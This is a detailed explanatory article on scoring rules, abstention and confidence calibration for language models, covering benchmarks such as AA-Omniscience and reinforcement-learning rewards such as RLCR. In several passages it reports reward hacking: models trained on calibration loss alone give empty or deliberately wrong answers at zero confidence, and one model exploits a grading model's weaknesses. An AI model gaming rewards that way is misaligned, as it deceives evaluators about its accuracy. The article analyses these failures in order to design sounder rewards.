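A penalty for wrong answers gives a model a reason to abstain but doesn't identify which answers are wrong. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) studied this problem by testing the openly available model Qwen3-14B with thresholds of 65% and 85%. They asked the model whether each of its answers was true, recalibrated the resulting probabilities on questions from the trivia collection TriviaQA, and withheld any answer whose probability fell below the threshold. On new TriviaQA questions, this filter released 20% of the answers, and 23% of those were wrong. A separate checker, which they trained to recognize the model's right answers, released 31%, and 14.5% of those were wrong.

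Averaged over the two thresholds, both methods scored worse than never answering on NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, though the checker did better than the filter. Some of the apparent errors may be correct answers worded in a way the automatic grader didn't recognize. Even so, confidence estimates that are useful on one set of questions can be too high on another, and a fixed threshold then lets through too many errors.

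### From thresholds to the Brier score

A single penalty tests only one point on the probability scale. With a threshold of 75%, a model that is 76% sure and a model that is 99% sure will both answer, and if they give the same answer, they get the same score. The evaluator has to vary the threshold to distinguish them.

Suppose a model has confidence q in its answer and gives that answer whenever q is above t. It scores 1 for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong one. Let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For thresholds between 0 and q, the model answers and scores y, which contributes qy to the average over all thresholds. For thresholds between q and 1, it abstains and scores t. The area under the line t from q to 1 is (1 − q²)/2. The average score is therefore

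qy + (1 − q²)/2 = ½[1 + y − (q − y)²]

The two sides are equal because y² equals y when y is 0 or 1. The last term on the right, (q − y)², is the Brier score of the model's confidence in its answer. Averaging a test with three grades over all thresholds therefore produces a strictly proper scoring rule.

For example, a model that is 70% sure averages 0.955 across the thresholds if it is right and 0.255 if it is wrong. If its chance of being right really is 70%, its expected score is 0.745. A model that answers at every threshold scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so its expected score is only 0.70. The difference of 0.045 is half of (1 − p)², the excess Brier loss from claiming certainty. A model that abstains at every threshold averages 0.5, so always answering beats always abstaining only if more than half of the answers are right.

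The separate y in the formula also rewards correct answers, which the Brier score of a confidence does not. A model that states its confidence honestly has an expected score of ½(1 + p²), which increases with p, so it should give the answer to which it assigns the highest probability. This closes the loophole in ConfidenceBench, because choosing an answer known to be wrong and stating 0% confidence earns only 0.5, the same as giving no answer.

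Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same result on a scale from −1 to 1 and use it as a reward in training. They also show that giving more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, in proportion to 1/(t(1 − t)), leads to a version of the log score. Schervish's theorem assigns the same weights to the log score.

The choice of scale matters when an evaluator averages over thresholds. At any one threshold, deducting L points for an error is equivalent to awarding t points for an abstention, but converting to penalties divides the scores by 1 − t, which gives high thresholds more weight. With penalties, the average over all t is q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. This rule is also strictly proper, but a model that answers at every threshold and is wrong once has an average of minus infinity.

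The four thresholds in the *Nature* experiment (0%, 50%, 75% and 90%) give a coarse approximation of this average. The derivation also assumes that a model behaves as if it had one fixed confidence in its answer, abstaining when the threshold is above that confidence and answering when it is below. Real models only approximate this. In Kalai and colleagues' data, abstention increased with the threshold in all cases but one.

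### Does a flat answer claim certainty?

The usual convention gives an unqualified answer a probability of one. One reason to accept this is that the reader gets no warning that the answer might be wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, without telling them to guess. DeepSeek replied "Perfect Guard Group Buy", Claude named a closed-end investment fund, and ChatGPT gave an answer but mentioned that the meaning depends on the context. All three answers were false. A reader who believed either of the unqualified answers would have been as badly misled as by an explicit claim of certainty.

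A flat answer is even harder to excuse as a guess when the prompt in effect sets a high confidence threshold. DeepSeek-V3 gave wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday although the researchers had asked it to answer only if it knew.

A student who answers every question on an exam with no penalty for wrong answers is responding sensibly to the rules, so the examiner can't conclude that the student was sure of every answer. GPT-5-mini's errors on SimpleQA rose from 21% to 77% when it was told to guess, although its knowledge was the same. Treating all of those answers as claims of certainty would make a model that followed its instructions look highly overconfident. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues say that a model can't be overconfident under an open rubric with no penalty for errors.

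The confidence implied by a flat answer therefore depends on the rule under which the model gave it. If the evaluator stated a confidence threshold for answering, an answer implies only that the model's confidence was above it. The evaluator can check this by comparing the share of right answers with the threshold. If the evaluator stated no rule, scoring the answer as if it had a probability of one measures the loss to a reader who believes it completely, but the score is weak evidence about the model's internal confidence. The evaluator can estimate that confidence better with the methods in the previous section.

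Partly hedged answers are harder to classify. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark called AA-Omniscience, which has four grades: correct, partly correct, incorrect and not attempted. Its instructions to the grading model include a question about who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy, to which the right answer is Carl Ginet. If a model replies that it doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, the reply counts as not attempted. It gets the same grade as "I don't know", even though it narrows the answer to two names, while "Carl Ginet" alone would be graded correct. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that grades of right, wrong and abstain are deliberately simple and don't handle phrases such as "I would guess".

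### When users don't state a threshold

Kalai and colleagues also raise an objection to their own proposal. People seldom tell a chatbot how sure it should be before answering, and a model could learn to abstain when a question mentions penalties but guess the rest of the time. Its scores on open rubrics would then be a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use. The experiment gives this worry some support, because GPT-5 scored 0.18 at L = 1 when given the rule but only 0.05 without it, so it could abstain more than it did by default.

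One argument for stating the rule is that an unstated penalty tests whether the model has guessed the examiner's preferences. A model that answers only when it is more than 75% sure will seem too cautious at L = 1 and too bold at L = 9. OpenAI's published guidance for its models ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but it doesn't set the size of the penalty. A company that builds a product on a language model can also write a threshold into the model's standing instructions, even if its customers never mention one. Tests at several stated thresholds show whether the model would follow such an instruction.

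Some questions also give clues about how harmful a mistake would be. A made-up expansion of an acronym usually does little harm, but an invented load limit for a lift could be dangerous, and overstating the limit is worse than understating it. Kalai and colleagues suggest that tests with suitable but unstated penalties could measure whether models distinguish such cases, though it is hard to agree on how bad each mistake would be.

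It seems best to report results under both unstated scoring with a fixed penalty, which measures how a model behaves by default, and stated thresholds, which measure whether users and companies can change that behaviour. Plain accuracy with the scoring unstated measures neither, because it rewards guessing when the model hasn't been told to guess.

### Questions that have no answer

Every question on SimpleQA has an answer, and a model abstains only because it might not know that answer. Other questions shouldn't get a direct answer from anyone. Terven and colleagues mention AbstentionBench, a benchmark covering several reasons for withholding an answer, including missing information and false premises. "How old was Marie Curie when she won her third Nobel Prize?" has a false premise, because she won two. "My train leaves an hour after yours, so when does it leave?" lacks the information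 needed to answer it.

The confidence threshold is irrelevant to unanswerable questions, since every direct answer has a zero chance of being right. The grader can count abstaining, or pointing out the problem, as the correct response. Kalai and colleagues give an example from a test of social bias in which a Christian and a Muslim both fled the scene of a bombing, and the test-taker must say who probably planted the bomb. The correct response is that nobody can tell. A model that never answered anything would get full marks on a test containing only unanswerable questions, so a test needs answerable questions too.

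### The Omniscience index

AA-Omniscience applies a penalty of 1 for wrong answers to questions that do have answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models have no access to search. The index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. Partly correct answers and abstentions score zero.

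When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8. It answered 36% of the questions correctly and about 31% incorrectly. GPT-5, on its high reasoning setting, got 39% right but about 49% wrong, for a score of roughly −10.

A model that refused every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues call this a limitation and suggest a penalty of 0.5 for wrong answers, which would lower the confidence needed to justify answering from 50% to 33%. But the fourth-place result follows from the chosen penalty. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, a user would have been better off with no answers than with those from 33 of the models. Someone who disagrees has to argue that errors do less harm than that. Even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

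The low scores also reflect how Jackson and colleagues chose the questions. They tested candidates on models from many laboratories to make sure the final set was hard enough, which makes models look more overconfident than they are in general. Suppose a model is well calibrated and 80% sure of each of a hundred answers. If an evaluator keeps mainly the questions that this model and similar ones got wrong, the model's accuracy on those questions will be far below 80%. Comparing models' scores is more informative than looking at how far each score is from zero, although the comparison may be biased too, since GPT-5 wrote and filtered the questions.

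The prompt is only partly an open rubric, because it states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer but doesn't state the penalty for a wrong answer. A model that abstained whenever it was less than 90% sure would be following the prompt, but it would lose points on average by withholding answers it was 50% to 90% sure of.

Scores have risen a lot since then. The October 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy. On 1 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable had the highest accuracy, at 68%. The table, calculated from the published results, shows what Gemini and Fable would score with other penalties if they gave the same answers.

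| Model | Right | Wrong | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.6% | 4.6% | 59 | 54 | 45 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 68 | 46 | 2 | −130 |

Fable is ahead for penalties below about 0.5, and Gemini is ahead above that. For a user who can easily check answers, Fable's extra knowledge may be worth more than its extra errors. Gemini is the better choice for someone who has to rely on unchecked answers, since about 93% of its definite answers were right, compared with 76% for Fable. Fable might have abstained more often if the prompt had mentioned a penalty of 9, so its score of −130 describes its behaviour only under this prompt.

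Artificial Analysis also publishes a *hallucination rate*, the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly. The rate is easy to misread because it ignores correct answers. A model that gets 99 questions right and one wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%, while one that gets 10 wrong and refuses the other 90 has a rate of 10%. In an earlier version of the results, Artificial Analysis listed a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, as having the lowest rate, 1%, although other models led on accuracy and on the index. In the November results the lowest rate was 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon, whose place outside the top three implies that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

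This rate now affects a widely quoted ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience has a weight of 10% in the index, and one minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%. Abstaining can therefore improve a model's overall rank, which was impossible on most of the benchmarks in Kalai and colleagues' survey.

But combining the two measures can also penalize a right answer. Suppose a model gets 68 questions out of 100 right and 22 wrong, and abstains on 10. If it then answers one of those 10 correctly, its accuracy rises by one point, which adds 0.10 to the overall index. But its hallucination rate also rises by 2.2 points, from 22/32 to 22/31, which subtracts 0.11. The overall score falls slightly even though the model made no new mistakes. The number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, which Artificial Analysis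 already publishes, doesn't have this defect.

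## Using a scoring rule as a training reward

Scoring rules can also shape a model's confidence during training. Developers commonly train models on mathematics, programming and other problems whose answers a program can check. In this form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several solutions to each problem, and the program gives 1 point to each right answer and 0 to each wrong one. Training then makes the solutions that score above the group's average more likely.

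Under this reward, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer earns 0, whether the model adds "5% sure" or "100% sure". *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that the reward therefore doesn't discourage confident errors. The reward doesn't favour exaggeration either, so earlier training and chance can determine the stated confidence.

### Adding the Brier loss

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed a small change called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons about the problem, gives an answer, and then states a confidence q that the answer is right. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

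y − (q − y)²

This is correctness minus the Brier loss. It also equals the average score over all confidence thresholds from the previous section, apart from scale and a constant.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 |

Suppose the answer has a chance p of being right. The expected Brier loss is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², so the expected reward is

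p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q = p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the best confidence is the true chance of being right. The expected reward is then p², which increases with p, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. If it gives one city a 60% chance of being the right answer and another 30%, naming the first city earns 0.36 on average and naming the second earns 0.09.

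Without the point for correctness, the reward would have the same loophole as ConfidenceBench, since a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would get a perfect score. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier loss alone, it began to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero. They prevented this by applying the reward only to the part of the text where the model discusses and states its confidence.

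### Why the log score fails

Replacing the Brier loss with the log loss preserves the incentive to state an honest confidence, because the log score is also proper. But the expected reward for an honest report becomes

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The expected reward for an honest attempt is negative whenever p, the model's chance of answering correctly, is below about 0.65. At p = 0.5, for example, it is −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets a reward of exactly 0, which is better than the honest attempt's expected reward on any such question.

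With honest reports, a likelier answer never has a lower expected reward if, at every confidence, being right earns at least as much as being wrong. This is because, as p increases, the expected reward changes at a rate equal to the reward for a right answer minus the reward for a wrong one, both at confidence p. In RLCR, this difference at confidence q is 2q, which is never negative. With the log loss, it is 1 + ln(q/(1 − q)), which is negative when q is below about 27%. Giving more than one point for correctness doesn't solve the problem, because the logarithm has no lower limit as q approaches zero.

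Damani and colleagues tested this with a guessing game. The model saw up to five past draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer "−1", which was never right, with a confidence of 0. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 such games. Trained with the Brier loss, the model predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly and had an ECE of 0.02. Trained with the log loss, it answered "−1" in nearly every game, so its accuracy was 0%, but its Brier score and ECE were both 0.00, the best possible score.

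The same model did not collapse when trained with the log loss on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. Its accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for RLCR. The instructions for the guessing game mentioned giving up, which made that option unusually easy to discover.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, later found the problem on ordinary datasets. The table shows the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model after training with different rewards. In the version of HotpotQA they used, some of the paragraphs needed to answer a question may be missing. DeepMath is a collection of mathematics problems.

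| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 39.4% |
| Correctness minus Brier loss | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 38.0% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier loss | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness minus log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the Brier loss changes the expected reward for an honest report to 2p² − p, which is negative when p is below 50%. The weight RLCR gives the Brier loss is therefore the largest that doesn't create an incentive to give wrong answers. Accuracy on HotpotQA fell by the largest proportion on the hard questions, where an honest attempt has the lowest expected reward. Late in training, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with zero confidence. But the log loss did little harm on the original HotpotQA, as in Damani and colleagues' experiment,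 so an incentive to give wrong answers doesn't always lower accuracy much.

Tan and colleagues also tried scaling the log loss down to about 19% of its size, which removes the incentive whenever confidence is above roughly 0.5%. Accuracy stayed close to that of correctness-only training. A developer who prefers the log score can therefore shrink it and rule out more extreme confidences.

### Results on HotpotQA

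In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained a base model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that many answers would be uncertain. They then tested the model on 1,000 new questions with both relevant paragraphs present.

The table includes the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the confidences don't help separate right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means they separate them perfectly.

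| Training | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, with a second model judging the answers | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.69 |

After correctness-only training, the Brier score and the ECE both equaled the error rate, as they would for a model that always gives 100% confidence. Almost all of the trained model's confidences were indeed between 90% and 100%. RLCR produced confidences across the whole range, and its accuracy was 0.9 points lower than with correctness-only training, well within the margin of error of about 3 points.

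Most of the improvement in the Brier score came from calibration. If the correctness-only model had assigned 63% confidence to every answer, its score would have fallen from 0.37 to 0.233. RLCR's 0.21 is only slightly better, so its confidences were still fairly weak at identifying wrong answers.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to correctness-only training, because that model had not been trained to state its confidence. The researchers elicited a confidence by appending an unfinished sentence to its answer for the model to complete. To check how much the prompt mattered, they asked the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty first, as RLCR does. Its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose only to 0.09, so the reward mattered much more than the analysis.

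The base model was already badly overconfident on HotpotQA before correctness-only training, and its ECE improved during training because more of its answers became right. On six other datasets, accuracy barely changed (53.3% before training and 53.9% after), while the ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. The model's confidences therefore became less accurate on unfamiliar questions, which is consistent with the GPT-4 charts from before and after reinforcement learning.

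### Other subjects and mathematics

Averaged over the same six datasets, RLCR had an accuracy of 56.2% and an ECE of 0.21, which is less than half the ECE of correctness-only training but far above the 0.03 that RLCR achieved on HotpotQA. Results varied widely between datasets. On SimpleQA, RLCR got 12.1% of the questions right and had a Brier score of 0.24, compared with 0.88 for correctness-only training, but giving 12% confidence on every question would have scored 0.11.

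One SimpleQA question asked who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The answer is Annick Bricaud. The correctness-only model named Laurence C. Smith with 100% confidence, and the RLCR model named "Dr. David W. Schiedek" with 25%. Both answers were wrong, but the correctness-only model's Brier loss was 1 and the RLCR model's was 0.0625. The RLCR model still made up a name, but a reader could tell from its stated confidence that the answer was probably wrong.

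The ranking reversed on CommonsenseQA, a set of easy multiple-choice questions that both models answered correctly about 91% of the time. The correctness-only model had an ECE of 0.09, because it was nearly certain of its answers, as usual, and most of them were right. RLCR had an ECE of 0.30, which at that accuracy must come mostly from underconfidence.

Damani and colleagues also trained models on 15,000 mathematics problems. In one version, they first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples with detailed analyses of uncertainty written by another model.

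| Training on mathematics | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | Accuracy, other subjects | ECE, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning, then RLCR | 72.2% | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.18 |

Fine-tuning before RLCR gave the best calibration, but accuracy in subjects other than mathematics fell below that of the base model. The researchers read the answers and found that the model often worked out the right one and then wrote an unrelated number in its place. Warning against this in the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%, so most of the drop came from a habit learned in mathematics training rather than from lost knowledge.

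A second model that judges the answers had the same ECE as RLCR on mathematics, 0.10. On other subjects its ECE was 0.33, or 0.27 in a version that minimized the Brier loss. RLCR was slightly better on those subjects, and it doesn't require running two models.

### Rewards averaged over thresholds

Wu and colleagues first tried to train a 4-billion-parameter model to follow confidence thresholds directly. Each training question came with a randomly chosen threshold and the matching penalty for errors. The model learned to abstain more, but the threshold hardly affected its behavior, and it abstained even when errors carried no penalty.

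They then trained the model to state a confidence, using the average reward over all thresholds. The table gives results for BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. The third column is the Brier score the model would get by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence on every problem.

| Model | Accuracy | Always its own accuracy | Actual Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
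| 4B model, correctness only | 36.1% | 0.231 | 0.518 | 0.786 |
| 4B model, averaged reward | 39.5% | 0.239 | 0.161 | 0.902 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.218 | 0.208 | 0.706 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | 0.248 | 0.387 | 0.699 |

The small model was much better than GPT-5 at recognizing its own errors, although it made almost twice as many. But the small model had been trained on mathematics with this reward, whereas Wu and colleagues only asked the larger models to state their confidence. The comparison is also limited to four models from 2025.

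The evidence is mixed on whether calibration is a skill that carries over to other subjects, as Wu and colleagues describe it. On SimpleQA, training on mathematics lowered the small model's Brier score from 0.762 to 0.341. But the model got only 5.8% of the questions right, so it could have scored 0.058 by always reporting 0% confidence.

Confidence estimates can also come from the *critic*, a second network that some reinforcement learning methods train to predict the reward. Because it minimizes squared error, it learns to estimate the chance of success even when the reward depends only on correctness. Its Brier score on BeyondAIME was 0.141, better than that of the stated confidences, but on SimpleQA it was 0.525, considerably worse.

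### Rewards that favour caution

RLCR penalizes overstating and understating confidence equally. Tan and colleagues compared it with rewards that treat the two errors differently but still give no incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. The most cautious of these is the average over penalties from the previous section, which gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is 70%, stating 90% lowers the expected reward by 0.130, while stating 50% lowers it by 0.047. Under RLCR, either error lowers it by 0.04.

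In tests on three models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters, the rewards mostly had the predicted effects. Training only for correctness produced the most overconfidence, and more cautious rewards produced less. On one set of mathematics problems, both RLCR and the most cautious reward gave good calibration.

Tan and colleagues say that accuracy stayed broadly similar across these rewards, but the most cautious one did noticeably worse on DeepMath, with 22.6% accuracy on the medium problems compared with 39.4% for correctness-only training. Although the most likely answer provably earns the most reward, training isn't guaranteed to find it.

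### Confidences that the model never tries

Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model writes. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers from three models before this kind of training and found that fewer than 5% had a stated confidence below 50%. They also proved that the training signal for each confidence value is proportional to how often the model uses it. A model that writes "30%" once in a thousand attempts can therefore rarely learn that 30% would have received a higher reward.

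RLCR training lowered Qwen3-8B's ECE but did not improve its AUROC. The model mostly switched between a few high confidence values. Its accuracy was 39% lower on one set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 10% lower. On HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues also got weaker results with Qwen3-8B (ECE 0.23, AUROC 0.58) than with Qwen2.5-7B.

Wang and colleagues therefore add a stage of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the answers are right, the target is 80% for each right answer and 30% for each wrong one. The average target across all 50 answers is then 60%, the same as the success rate. The model is then trained on equal numbers of examples for each target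 value. It learns the confidence from every example but the reasoning only from those with right answers.

With this preparation, RLCR's average ECE fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other subjects. Accuracy rose by nearly two points in both cases. The extra stage also lowered the ECE of four other methods that reward calibration. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* instead proposes replacing the written number with an output that training can adjust directly.

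### Rewards for abstaining

A simpler approach gives a fixed reward for "I don't know". In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and r for abstaining, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the probability p of being right is above (1 + r)/2. They trained two small models on four-option questions from medical entrance exams.

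| Reward r | Threshold | Granite 2B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen3 4B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

Granite was right about 47% of the time before training. A model that can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones should always abstain when the threshold exceeds its accuracy, and after training Granite did so at a threshold of 65%. Qwen was better at distinguishing them, and at the same threshold it was right on 82% of the questions it answered. The test sets contained only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

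Granite almost never abstained on open-ended mathematics problems before training, and training with an abstention reward of −0.25 left the rate at zero. The model produced too few abstentions for the reward to reinforce, and the same problem occurs with rare confidence values.

Terven and colleagues kept the reward for abstaining at zero when they trained Qwen3-14B. Changing other parts of the training, such as whether the penalty for an error followed the threshold stated in the question or stayed fixed, did not help consistently. They averaged scores over two thresholds, with zero being the score for never answering. The original model scored −0.141 when told the threshold, and models trained with four versions of reinforcement learning scored between −0.027 and 0.009. Withholding the original model's doubtful answers worked better, scoring 0.024 with recalibrated confidences and 0.042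 with the separately trained checker.

They suggest one reason why the training may have worked poorly. Their reward subtracts the threshold from the score of every answer, right or wrong, and the algorithm then compares several attempts at the same question. If the model answers in every attempt, the subtraction affects all the scores equally and doesn't change the comparison. The model therefore learns about the penalty for answering only when it abstains in some of its attempts.

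*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) adds that training with a fixed penalty teaches a model only one balance between errors and abstentions, so a user who wants a different balance generally needs another model or more training. If the model states its confidence instead, each user can apply their own threshold to it.

### When the answer is itself a forecast

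The log score is safer as a reward when the question asks only for the probability of an event. The model can't switch to an event that is easier to predict, so it gains nothing by sabotaging its answer. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, trained models this way, but had to deal with noise in individual outcomes. If a fair die lands on six, for example, a forecast of 100% gets the highest reward for that question, even though the true probability was one in six.

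Levy measured the effect with arithmetic problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. In one condition, software replaced each answer with either 0 or 100 at random, using the answer as the percentage chance of 100. A model trained on these outcomes did nearly as well in one run as a model trained on the exact answers, but in another run its performance was closer to that of a model given no information about the answers.

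For real events, Levy therefore used Polymarket prices on 512 heavily traded questions as the targets. After training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters matched the prices better than the much larger Claude Sonnet 3.5 did. This shows that the model learned to agree with the market, but not that it learned to predict the events better than the market does.

### Model sizes and commercial use

All of these experiments used models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, and the same rewards may affect the largest models differently. Damani and colleagues suspect that larger models are more likely to exploit a reward that favors deliberate errors. Wu and colleagues, who work mainly at ByteDance, tested their reward on a small open model, not on one of the company's products. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not seem to have reported using a proper scoring rule to train the stated confidence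 of their released models.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a stage of reinforcement learning for "knowledge calibration", which rewards a model for abstaining when it doesn't know the answer. The model made fewer confident errors as training went on, while its accuracy stayed about the same on questions the developers had classified as known to it.

The developers had previously tried a reward with five levels. From best to worst, these were a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, an abstention, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Another model judged each answer's confidence from its wording, and the model in training learned to exploit that judge's weaknesses. RLCR avoids this problem because a program can score a numerical confidence without interpreting the wording.
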